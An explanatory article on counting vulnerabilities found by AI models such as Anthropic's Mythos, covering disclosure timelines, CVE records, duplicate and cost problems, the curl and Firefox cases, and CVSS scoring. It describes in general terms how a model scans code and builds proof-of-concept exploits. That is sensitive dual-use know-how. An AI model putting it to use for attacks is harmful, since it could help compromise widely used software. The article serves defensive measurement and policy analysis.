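# Counting AI-Found Software Vulnerabilities or Measuring Their Severity and Use in Attacks

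## How a software flaw becomes an attack

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking over a machine without a password. Large programs have always contained such flaws. Developers fix flaws as they learn of them, and attackers look for the ones that nobody has fixed yet. Finding the subtle ones used to require rare skill and patience. Since 2024, AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text and code) have also been finding them, and they now find thousands.

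The present dispute began with one of these systems, Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from general release because its skill at finding flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also included more than forty other organisations and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. It widened access in August by adding the successor model, Claude Mythos 5, to its code-scanning product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026), and in October it began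 moving Glasswing's members into a broader programme for vetted security professionals.

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that it and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Sceptics replied that the wave of attacks that might be expected from such a dangerous tool had not happened. Whether these claims conflict depends on what has to happen between finding a flaw and using it in an attack.

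### The stages from flaw to harm

For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, according to the 22 May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). When a device connects to a bank's server, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity, and a library such as wolfSSL checks the signature. The flaw let a forged certificate pass that check.

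A finding starts as a candidate report, which is a claim by a person or a tool that a flaw exists at a certain place in the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a glossary for the company's public tally of open-source findings, defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produced, before anyone has checked whether it is real.

A suspected flaw becomes a confirmed vulnerability when somebody reproduces it and agrees that it is real. Anthropic pays outside security firms to do this for many of its open-source findings, and sends others straight to the project's maintainers without that check. A confirmed vulnerability may be neither new nor likely to be fixed. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts as valid some bugs that others had already reported, and some that the maintainer will probably never fix because the faulty code is hard to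 reach.

A severity rating is a judgement of how bad a flaw could be. It is usually a word (low, medium, high or critical), often with a number from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In Anthropic's process, the model, the outside firm and the maintainer may each rate the same finding, and their ratings may differ. The dashboard lists the wolfSSL flaw as critical.

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce an unauthorised effect. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL that forged certificates. An attacker could use them to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

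An exploit that works in a laboratory needs further work before it is weaponized, meaning reliable against real targets, often many at once. Google Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, explains that its bug reports typically reveal one link in a longer exploit chain, and that an attacker must do substantial further work to complete the chain and make it reliable. In the wolfSSL case, an attacker would also have to direct victims' connections to the fake server for the forged certificate to have any effect.

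An attack also requires exposed systems, meaning unpatched machines that run the vulnerable version and that an attacker can reach. "Billions of devices" refers to the library's users, and the number of exposed devices at any moment is smaller by an unknown amount. A patch reduces that number only as people install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, makes this point about chips and their drivers, where a fix may pass from one company to another before it reaches anyone's phone, and nothing is fixed for the user until the update is on the device.

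An attack takes place when someone uses the exploit on a system without its owner's permission. Security people then describe the vulnerability as "exploited in the wild". Anthropic's update on wolfSSL describes a patch and an exploit built in testing, but mentions no attack. Harm is the damage an attack causes, such as stolen money or a closed hospital. There may be very little harm if the intruder finds nothing of value.

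No single body follows a flaw along this whole path, and the records get thinner towards the end of it.

| Stage | Who records it |
|---|---|
| Candidate report | The finder, usually in private |
| Confirmed vulnerability | The maintainer or an outside reviewer; after disclosure, usually a public CVE record |
| Severity rating | The finder, the reviewer, the maintainer and the issuer of the CVE record, each separately |
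| Working exploit | The finder; public collections such as Exploit-DB and Metasploit, if someone publishes the code |
| Weaponized exploit | Nobody as a matter of routine; defenders sometimes catch one in use |
| Exposed systems | Each owner for its own machines; outsiders estimate the rest by scanning the internet |
| Attack | Victims and the firms they call in; catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities, such as that of the US agency CISA |
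| Harm | Victims, insurers, courts and regulators, with no common register |

The order is not fixed either. Attackers sometimes find and use a flaw before any defender has so much as a candidate report.

### CVE records

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry for one disclosed vulnerability. Its standard identifier, such as CVE-2026-5194 for the wolfSSL flaw, lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises organisations to issue these records, each for an agreed range of products or research. Many of these organisations are software suppliers, and others are open-source foundations, national response teams, research groups and companies that pay rewards for bug reports. If the supplier cannot or will not act, a finder can turn to an issuer of last resort such as MITRE, an American non-profit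 organisation. MITRE looks for reasonable evidence that the flaw exists before publishing a record, and does not publish records for flaws that are still private.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organization issuing a CVE record judges whether a report fits this definition. If the supplier accepts that a vulnerability exists, other issuers should normally agree. A CVE record therefore doesn't imply that anyone has built an exploit or used one in an attack.

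The rules also define what counts as one vulnerability, which affects any total. Two mistakes count as one vulnerability if they do damage only in combination, and usually as two if developers can fix them independently. Some vulnerabilities never get a record, because a maintainer may ship the fix without publishing an advisory.

### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

A finder who publishes a flaw immediately also reveals it to attackers. If the finder instead keeps it private until the developer releases a fix, the wait may be very long. Project Zero's researchers worked this way for over a decade before they adopted deadlines, and they report that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

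The compromise is coordinated disclosure with a deadline. The finder reports the flaw privately and gives the developer a fixed period, by convention 90 days, to release a fix. Under Project Zero's policy, if the developer releases a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A developer whose fix is nearly ready can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days instead of 90. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them with no patch available. These deadlines are a custom, since the CVE Program does not require any particular disclosure policy.

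The custom assumes that discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the developer works on it. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) spell out this assumption in *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research. They cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities in a year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days if spread evenly. Most people would accept that risk, but the assumption looks less safe now. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, within six weeks of one another, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed silence ended.

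Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026, shortens the company's disclosure deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. The change applies to reports made on or after 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep the 90-day deadline under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Anthropic said it made the change because different models increasingly find the same bugs, but it gave no rate for this.

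Anthropic has not always published findings by its deadlines. Within weeks of the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, pointed to ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and remained unpublished. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still private after more than 90 days, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Anyone who wants to check a headline total therefore has to wait months for the details.

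### Zero-days and n-days

Disclosure also divides attacks into two kinds. In records of attacks, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before it is disclosed or before a fix is available, depending on the study, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. An n-day is a vulnerability that attackers use some number of days after disclosure, on systems whose owners have not yet patched. The same flaw can be both. For example, if someone had forged certificates against wolfSSL before the patch, that would have been a zero-day attack, and the same forgery against an unpatched device a month later would be an n-day attack.

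A patch helps attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. They compare the old code with the new to work out what the developer repaired, then attack machines that haven't installed the patch.

Anthropic uses "zero-day" more loosely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account that accompanied the April announcement, uses the term for any previously unknown flaw, whether or not attackers have used it. The "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" of that month were zero-days in this sense, so the phrase does not imply thousands of unreported attacks.

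### How a language model looks for flaws

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple procedure. They put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection, and essentially ask the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code for possible flaws, then runs the program to test them, adding diagnostic code or using a debugger where useful. It repeats these steps as needed. Finally, it reports either that it found no bug or that it found one, with steps to reproduce it and a proof-of-concept exploit, a small demonstration that the flaw is real.

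The model first ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting bug. A file of constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet may get a 5. The researchers then run many copies of the model in parallel, each on a different file so that they don't find the same bug hundreds of times. A final copy checks each report to determine whether the bug is real and important.

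Errors in how a program handles memory can also be checked automatically. A tool called Address Sanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory it should not, so a bug confirmed this way is unlikely to be imaginary. Other kinds of flaw lack such a clear test, so people have to check them. In an earlier exercise with Mozilla's Firefox browser, Anthropic had one researcher reproduce a finding on a separate virtual machine and two more confirm it before the team filed a report with a proposed patch. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

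All of this is vulnerability discovery. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an assessment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes it from exploit development, which means using a known vulnerability to do something unauthorised. For example, a buffer overflow occurs when a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Discovery means finding the faulty lines of code, while exploit development means working out the exact input that makes the overflow crash the program or, better for the attacker, run code the attacker chose.

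An AI model can find a flaw that is hard to exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg uses the number 65,535 to mark parts of a video frame that belong to no slice, but if a frame is cut into 65,536 slices, a real slice gets the same number. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of the picture, writes a few bytes where it should not, and crashes. Years of automated testing had missed this flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In wolfSSL, the same model both found a flaw and built a working exploit for it.

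An attacker needs both a vulnerability and an exploit for it, but doesn't always have to produce both. An n-day has already been publicly disclosed, so the attacker only has to build the exploit. This may be why exploits concerned Anthropic more than discoveries did. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned in testing by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into parts of exploits and join those parts into complete attacks. The total of more than ten thousand announced the same day is a count of discovered vulnerabilities.

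### Ten thousand flaws and few attacks

The sceptics' case, as Epoch AI reports it, was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that its release had led to no catastrophe. Later evidence gives them some support: by November 2026, Lbath and colleagues knew of attackers who had used AI agents but of no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to them. Put as a count, the reply to Anthropic is that almost none of the ten thousand flaws had been used in attacks. Suppose that is right, and take five as an invented figure for "almost none":

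- Vulnerabilities found and rated high or critical: 10,000
- Of these, vulnerabilities used in a known attack: 5

Both lines can be true at once. The first counts flaws at the third stage of the path, the severity rating, and the second counts flaws that reached the seventh stage, so neither number can be calculated from the other.

The small number of flaws known to have been used in attacks does not show that the flaws were harmless. Most of them may have been too hard to exploit, or in software that few attackers can reach. Attackers may have had easier ways in, or used some of the flaws without anyone noticing. Developers may also have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. In May 2026 most of the findings were still private, so attackers could exploit those flaws only if they had found them independently. At that date one would expect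 few known attacks using the ten thousand flaws, even if every flaw was dangerous.

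## What a count of AI-found vulnerabilities measures

Most of the ten thousand flaws were in the partners' own software, and few partners have published details. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview is better documented. Anthropic's May 2026 update gives a count for each stage, from the model's initial report of a possible flaw to the finished patch.

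### The open-source findings, stage by stage

By 22 May, the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 165 to be false alarms and 1,587 to be real. Of the real flaws, they rated 1,094 high or critical and 493 less severe.

| Stage on 22 May 2026 | Findings | Share |
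|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| High or critical in the model's own rating | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Checked by a person | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| High or critical, and reported to maintainers | 530 | includes 175 that nobody had checked |
| High or critical, and patched | 75 | 14% of the 530 |

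Not all of the 530 reported flaws are among the 1,094, because 175 of them count on the model's rating alone. Those 175 come from 1,129 unchecked findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers who asked for them without waiting for a check. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It gave several reasons for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day periods had not run out, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle.

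Either 23,019 or 75 would be accurate in a headline about this search, though the first number is about 300 times the second.

Anthropic also made a projection. It said that the search was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity, even if the model found nothing more. The calculation applies the reviewers' confirmation rate to everything that the model had rated high or critical:

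6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This projection assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones. Anthropic does not describe the 1,752 checked findings as a random sample, and if reviewers started with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. If the unchecked findings are confirmed half as often, the total is 1,094 plus about 1,390, or roughly 2,480. The projection also assumes that the 6,202 findings are all different flaws. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers might have rated some of those higher.

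Later results support part of the projection. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real, according to Anthropic's dashboard. The share of real findings therefore stayed high as reviewers checked many more. However, the figure of 3,900 depends more heavily on the severity ratings, which these results do not test.

The other totals had also grown by November. Outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, including 3,225 that no firm had reviewed, and it knew of 629 patches. Maintainers and others had issued 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, a similar kind of public notice, and one finding can have both.

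In VulnCheck's half-year review, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found in July that only 126 of the 23,019 candidate findings had led to a published CVE record, and took this as one sign that the claims for AI discovery had run ahead of the evidence. The comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,596 findings by late May, and an undisclosed flaw will not get a public record unless somebody else finds it. The 126 records are 0.5% of the candidates but about 8% of the findings that maintainers had received.

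### From a higher count to a more dangerous model

Large totals impress people, including experts. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) quoted a comment that the year was on pace to add about 100,000 bugs to the historical total, and agreed that "it is a new world out there." A reader replied that the bugs had been there all along and that people were now closing them faster than ever.

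To get from "more bugs found" to "a more dangerous model", one needs roughly the following premises:

1. Each finding in the total is a real flaw that the total has not already counted.
2. AI found the flaws behind the rise.
3. The model found more because it is better at finding flaws, and not because people searched more or searched old code for the first time.
4. The flaws published in a given month reflect what models could do in that month.
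5. A model that finds more flaws can do more harm.

The last of these questions depends on exploits and attackers' choices, and a count of discoveries contains no information about either. The other four are about the count itself.

#### Duplicates

Anthropic's totals have contained many duplicates. In November, the company lowered three of its dashboard figures, explaining that many of its reported findings were the same bugs as others it had found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked the change in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger had two entries marked as duplicates on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November, and Anthropic had withdrawn a further 419 entries.

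Duplicates make up about 23% of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck gives a rate of 4.4% because it divides by all 37,966 findings, but Anthropic can only mark a finding as a duplicate in this way once it is in the ledger. Anthropic's "true positive rate" could rise while duplicates accumulated, which VulnCheck finds odd, because that rate includes duplicates of real bugs. The 6,009 valid findings may therefore contain noticeably fewer than 6,009 different flaws.

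Different companies also find the same flaws. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noted several cases in which a patch came out before Anthropic had reported the flaw. Similarly, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, well before Anthropic reported it. Adding up several AI companies' totals therefore counts such flaws more than once. CVE records mostly avoid this problem, but they do not match findings one to one. For example, Anthropic's dashboard lists two CVE records for a single finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program.

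#### Who found the flaws

Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

Very few of these records mention AI. Lbath and colleagues searched the credits in each record, and lists that AI laboratories and security companies publish, for any AI system or its operator. They found 268 matching records in all of 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 matches made up 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter. The total number of records rose by 50,111, so those that name an AI system could account for less than 5% of the rise.

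That share is a lower bound, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher. Only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and finders who used an AI tool don't have to mention it. Companies also find flaws in their own products and publish them without crediting anyone. Oracle patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI for the surge, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). The records that suppliers and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8 times in a year, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues read this as a plausible sign that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far. This fits Microsoft's statement, but they write that the share of the rise due to AI remains unknown.

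Some of the rise may have little to do with discovery. Six issuers account for two thirds of the rise: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. VulnCheck reported in July that it had deliberately begun issuing more CVE records. When an issuer starts recording flaws that would previously have gone without a record, the total rises even if nobody is finding more flaws.

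Counts of the records credited to Anthropic differ widely. By November, VulnCheck had found 442 by reading CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel's code, nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard.

#### Spending and old flaws

Epoch AI objects that spending on the search rose at the same time as the model's ability. It found that high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The jump coincides with Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in free use and a similar programme at OpenAI. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

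One of Anthropic's campaigns gives an idea of what such a budget can buy. Anthropic ran its search about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and got several dozen findings for less than $20,000. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, so each finding cost at most $417 to $833. At those rates, ten thousand findings would cost at most about $4 million to $8 million in model use, not counting the cost of checking them. Real costs will vary a lot between programs, and later findings will probably be harder to get than early ones. Still, with a budget of $100 million, the total could grow a lot without any change in the model.

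There is some evidence that older or smaller models could have done this work. AISLE claims that small, freely available models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Pesoli and colleagues warn against this kind of test, because someone who points a model at the right piece of code has already done much of the searching. So AISLE's result does not show that a small model would have found those flaws on its own. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very capable at discovery, but that it is unclear how much better it is than earlier models on a fixed budget. Its clearer advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

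Old flaws also complicate the count, because a capable model reading code for the first time can find flaws that built up over many years. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that a model can find, and developers add 5 more each year. The first scan finds 80, which the developers fix, so a year later only 25 remain. If the model again finds four fifths, its count falls from 80 to 20 even though it is just as capable, because the first count mostly reflected how long flaws had been accumulating.

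Something like this is probably happening in 2026. Lbath and colleagues find that, among flaws whose age is known, severe ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Much of that increase comes from the general rise in records, and outside the Linux kernel, the flaw's age is known for only 2 to 3% of records.

Anthropic and others have sometimes presented the age of the flaws a model finds as a sign of how good the model is. Pesoli and colleagues object that a twenty-year-old flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, and that someone may have known about an old, unpatched flaw and kept quiet.

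#### Publication dates

Vulnerability records are published months after discovery. Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator of what its models can do. When Garrity counted 126 CVE records in July, many of the flaws the model had found were still within their disclosure periods, so the low number was weak evidence that the model had found little.

The lag can also make the number of published flaws jump even if the models find no more than before. Under Anthropic's new policy, a high-severity flaw that it reports on 15 December 2026 has a 90-day deadline, which falls on 15 March 2027. One that it reports on 13 February 2027 has a 30-day deadline, which falls on the same day. If Anthropic keeps to its deadlines, findings from two periods will come out together in February and March.

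### Two heavily tested programs

Software with easy-to-find vulnerabilities produces large counts, so counts from software that people had already searched thoroughly are more informative. The results from the two best-known examples, curl and Firefox, appear to conflict.

curl is an open-source tool and code library for transferring data, with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote on his blog in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found one vulnerability there, "as in singular one". It was of low severity, and four other reports were false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools. Since curl's developers had already used several AI scanners, Epoch AI suggested that those scanners had found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

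Later events make that explanation doubtful. Stenberg's post set off a wave of searching, according to AISLE (2026), and one curl release came with 18 CVE records, the most ever. On 24 August, Stenberg reported that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) recounts that AISLE then ran its own system on curl and found six flaws that received CVE records. AISLE sells this system and has an interest in the comparison, but curl's own developers confirm its record. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by October the company was credited with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. So curl still had flaws in May and August, and a count of one or zero showed what a particular tool found when people ran it in a particular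 way.

Anthropic later introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that repeatedly scans the open-source projects that join it (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the service emailed curl on 5 November to disclose 45 vulnerabilities. The scan rated one of them medium and 44 low, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.

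Stenberg found that 41 of the 45 reports identified actual problems, but he called their severity trivial and said no user had ever run into most of them. By VulnCheck's count, of the 34 reports that were public by 9 November, curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. One could therefore describe the same email as reporting 45 vulnerabilities, 41 problems or six confirmed vulnerabilities. If the count measured danger, Anthropic's models would have become 45 times as dangerous to curl between May and November, even though the worst new finding was rated medium.

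Firefox looks like much better evidence for a leap. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser over two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 for Firefox 150, about twelve times as many. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Firefox is far larger than curl, so it has more room for flaws, but people have tested both intensively for years.

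However, Mozilla changed more than the model. Pesoli and colleagues describe how Mozilla built a system around it that used Mozilla's existing equipment for fuzzing (feeding a program many malformed inputs to make it crash), generated new tests as it went, ran on many virtual machines at once and filtered out bugs Mozilla already knew about. Mozilla's engineers then sorted the results and checked the patches. The twelvefold increase is the combined effect of a better model, better tools, more computing and help from the people who know the code best. Nobody has published how much each contributed.

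A fair test would give two models the same version of a program, the same tools and the same budget. Neither the curl search nor the Firefox search did this. The curl results also depended on what others had already found, and the Firefox results also depended on how much Mozilla put into the search.

### What counts are good for

The counts still support a minimum claim about ability. A confirmed finding shows that a model, with the help it had, could find that flaw. A thousand confirmed findings in well-tested software are much stronger evidence than one impressive example, which might have been luck. The reviewers' high confirmation rate strengthens the evidence, because a tool that flagged everything would also produce a large total. Lbath and colleagues gave Mythos Preview their top grade for accuracy in discovery, which they reserve for expert-level results on code that experts and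 fuzzers had examined for years. But the counts are a poor basis for saying how much better one model is than another.

Counts can also be used to compare AI models if every model is tested on the same set of flaws. CyberGym, an academic test, uses 1,507 past vulnerabilities. AI models solved under 20% of it at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. Because the set is fixed, stocks of old flaws and duplicates do not distort the comparison, although differences in budget still can. But CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw and asks for an input that makes the program crash, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a large program. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no public test that measured discovery from source code and was still hard enough to separate the best models.

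The raw count of reports is the right measure of defenders' workload. It should include false alarms and duplicates, because someone has to read them to identify them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each report takes hours to days of work, and that better reports take longer to assess. In late October, curl was receiving about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Even at three hours each, ten reports a day would take thirty hours, which is full-time work for nearly four people.

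curl's developers changed their rules in response. Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, and only high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls the change part of a survival strategy and writes that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. For a project like this, a flood of minor flaws is a serious problem even if none of them would ever help an attacker.

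Anthropic has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Between 22 May and 2 November, its count of candidate vulnerabilities grew by about 91 a day, while the number it had reported to maintainers grew by about 21 a day. The number reported excludes duplicates that Anthropic had removed, but the backlog clearly grew.

Finally, counts over time can help show whether flaws are running out. Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has gone through all the existing code. Others think there are too many flaws to ever fix one by one. One earlier study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion so far in the code whose flaws they could date. But a falling count would be hard to interpret, since it could also mean that people had stopped looking. An empty list has the same problem,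 as curl showed in August.

Duplicates are more informative here than they are in a total. Suppose that one search of a program finds 60 flaws and a second, independent search finds 50, of which 30 are the same. The second search found half of the first search's 60 flaws, so a reasonable guess is that it found about half of all the flaws there are. Its 50 findings would then be half of the total:

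60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The searches have found 80 different flaws, which leaves about 20 still to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method works badly if the searches are not independent, and two companies that use similar models will tend to find and miss the same flaws. Their results will then overlap too much, which makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low. A rising number of duplicates may therefore mean that fewer flaws remain, or only that the searchers are using the same tools.

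### Cost per accepted finding

Many of these problems come from reporting a total without saying what went into it. Pesoli and colleagues propose a remedy. By "bugonomics" they mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing bugs, and they want companies to publish denominators as well as totals. One of their main measures is the cost per accepted finding:

(cost of generating candidates + checking them + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real vulnerabilities)

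They use the earlier Firefox exercise as an example. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 (19.6%) turned out to be vulnerabilities. Mozilla had to handle about five reports for each vulnerability, and eight for each of the 14 it rated high-severity. Anthropic did not publish the cost of the search. If it was between $5,000 and $20,000, the search cost $227 to $909 per vulnerability. If each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking adds $255 to $2,545. Under these assumptions, the total is about $480 to $3,450 per vulnerability, excluding the cost of preparing and reviewing patches.

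All the inputs except the numbers of reports and vulnerabilities are assumptions, and the range is wide. Still, the example shows that people's time may cost as much as the AI, or more. It also shows why it is wrong to say, as people often do, that one OpenBSD bug cost $20,000 to find. That sum covered the whole campaign, which produced several dozen findings. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

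Pesoli and colleagues list the figures that they think every such campaign should publish. Anthropic's dashboard already has some of them.

| What Pesoli and colleagues ask for | Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 37,966 |
| Candidates without duplicates | No total |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers accepted | No total; maintainers had responded to 3,635 |
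| Severity | Ratings by the model, the outside firm and the maintainer, where they exist |
| Patches | 629 |
| Hours spent on checking and on maintainers' review | Not given |
| Number of runs, and the cost of failed ones | Not given |
| Cost of computing and tools | Not given |

Most of the missing figures concern effort, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out the cost per accepted finding for Mythos Preview. Pesoli and colleagues also ask how long a search takes to reach its first useful finding, a measure that is harder to inflate by running the model for longer. Researchers could answer Epoch AI's question about a fixed budget if they had both figures for Mythos Preview and for an older model on the same code.

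## How severity scores work and what they leave out

A plain count gives a trivial flaw in curl the same weight as one that lets a stranger take over a server. Severity scores are the usual way to tell them apart. The most widely used system is CVSS, which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams. Two versions matter here, 3.1 and 4.0, and the same flaw can have a score under each.

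### The base score in version 3.1

The number that people usually quote is the base score. To produce it, a rater answers eight questions about the flaw. In FIRST's specification, seven of them have these numerical values:

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
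| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
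| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth metric, scope, records whether an attack can do damage beyond the part of the system that the flawed component controls. If it cannot, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

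base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the attack does reach further, a slightly different formula gives a higher score.

Take a flaw that an attacker can use over a network, reliably, with no login and no help from a victim, and that gives complete control of the system:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.87

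exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

base score = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical, so this flaw is critical. Changing one feature of the example at a time gives these scores:

| Change to the example | Base score |
|---|---|
| Somebody else has to act, for example by clicking a link | 8.8 |
| The attacker needs local access to the machine | 8.4 |
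| Success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 8.1 |
| The attacker can only shut the service down | 7.5 |
| The attacker can do only limited damage of all three kinds | 7.3 |

All of these are still high. A total of "high and critical" flaws can therefore include many that would only take a service offline.

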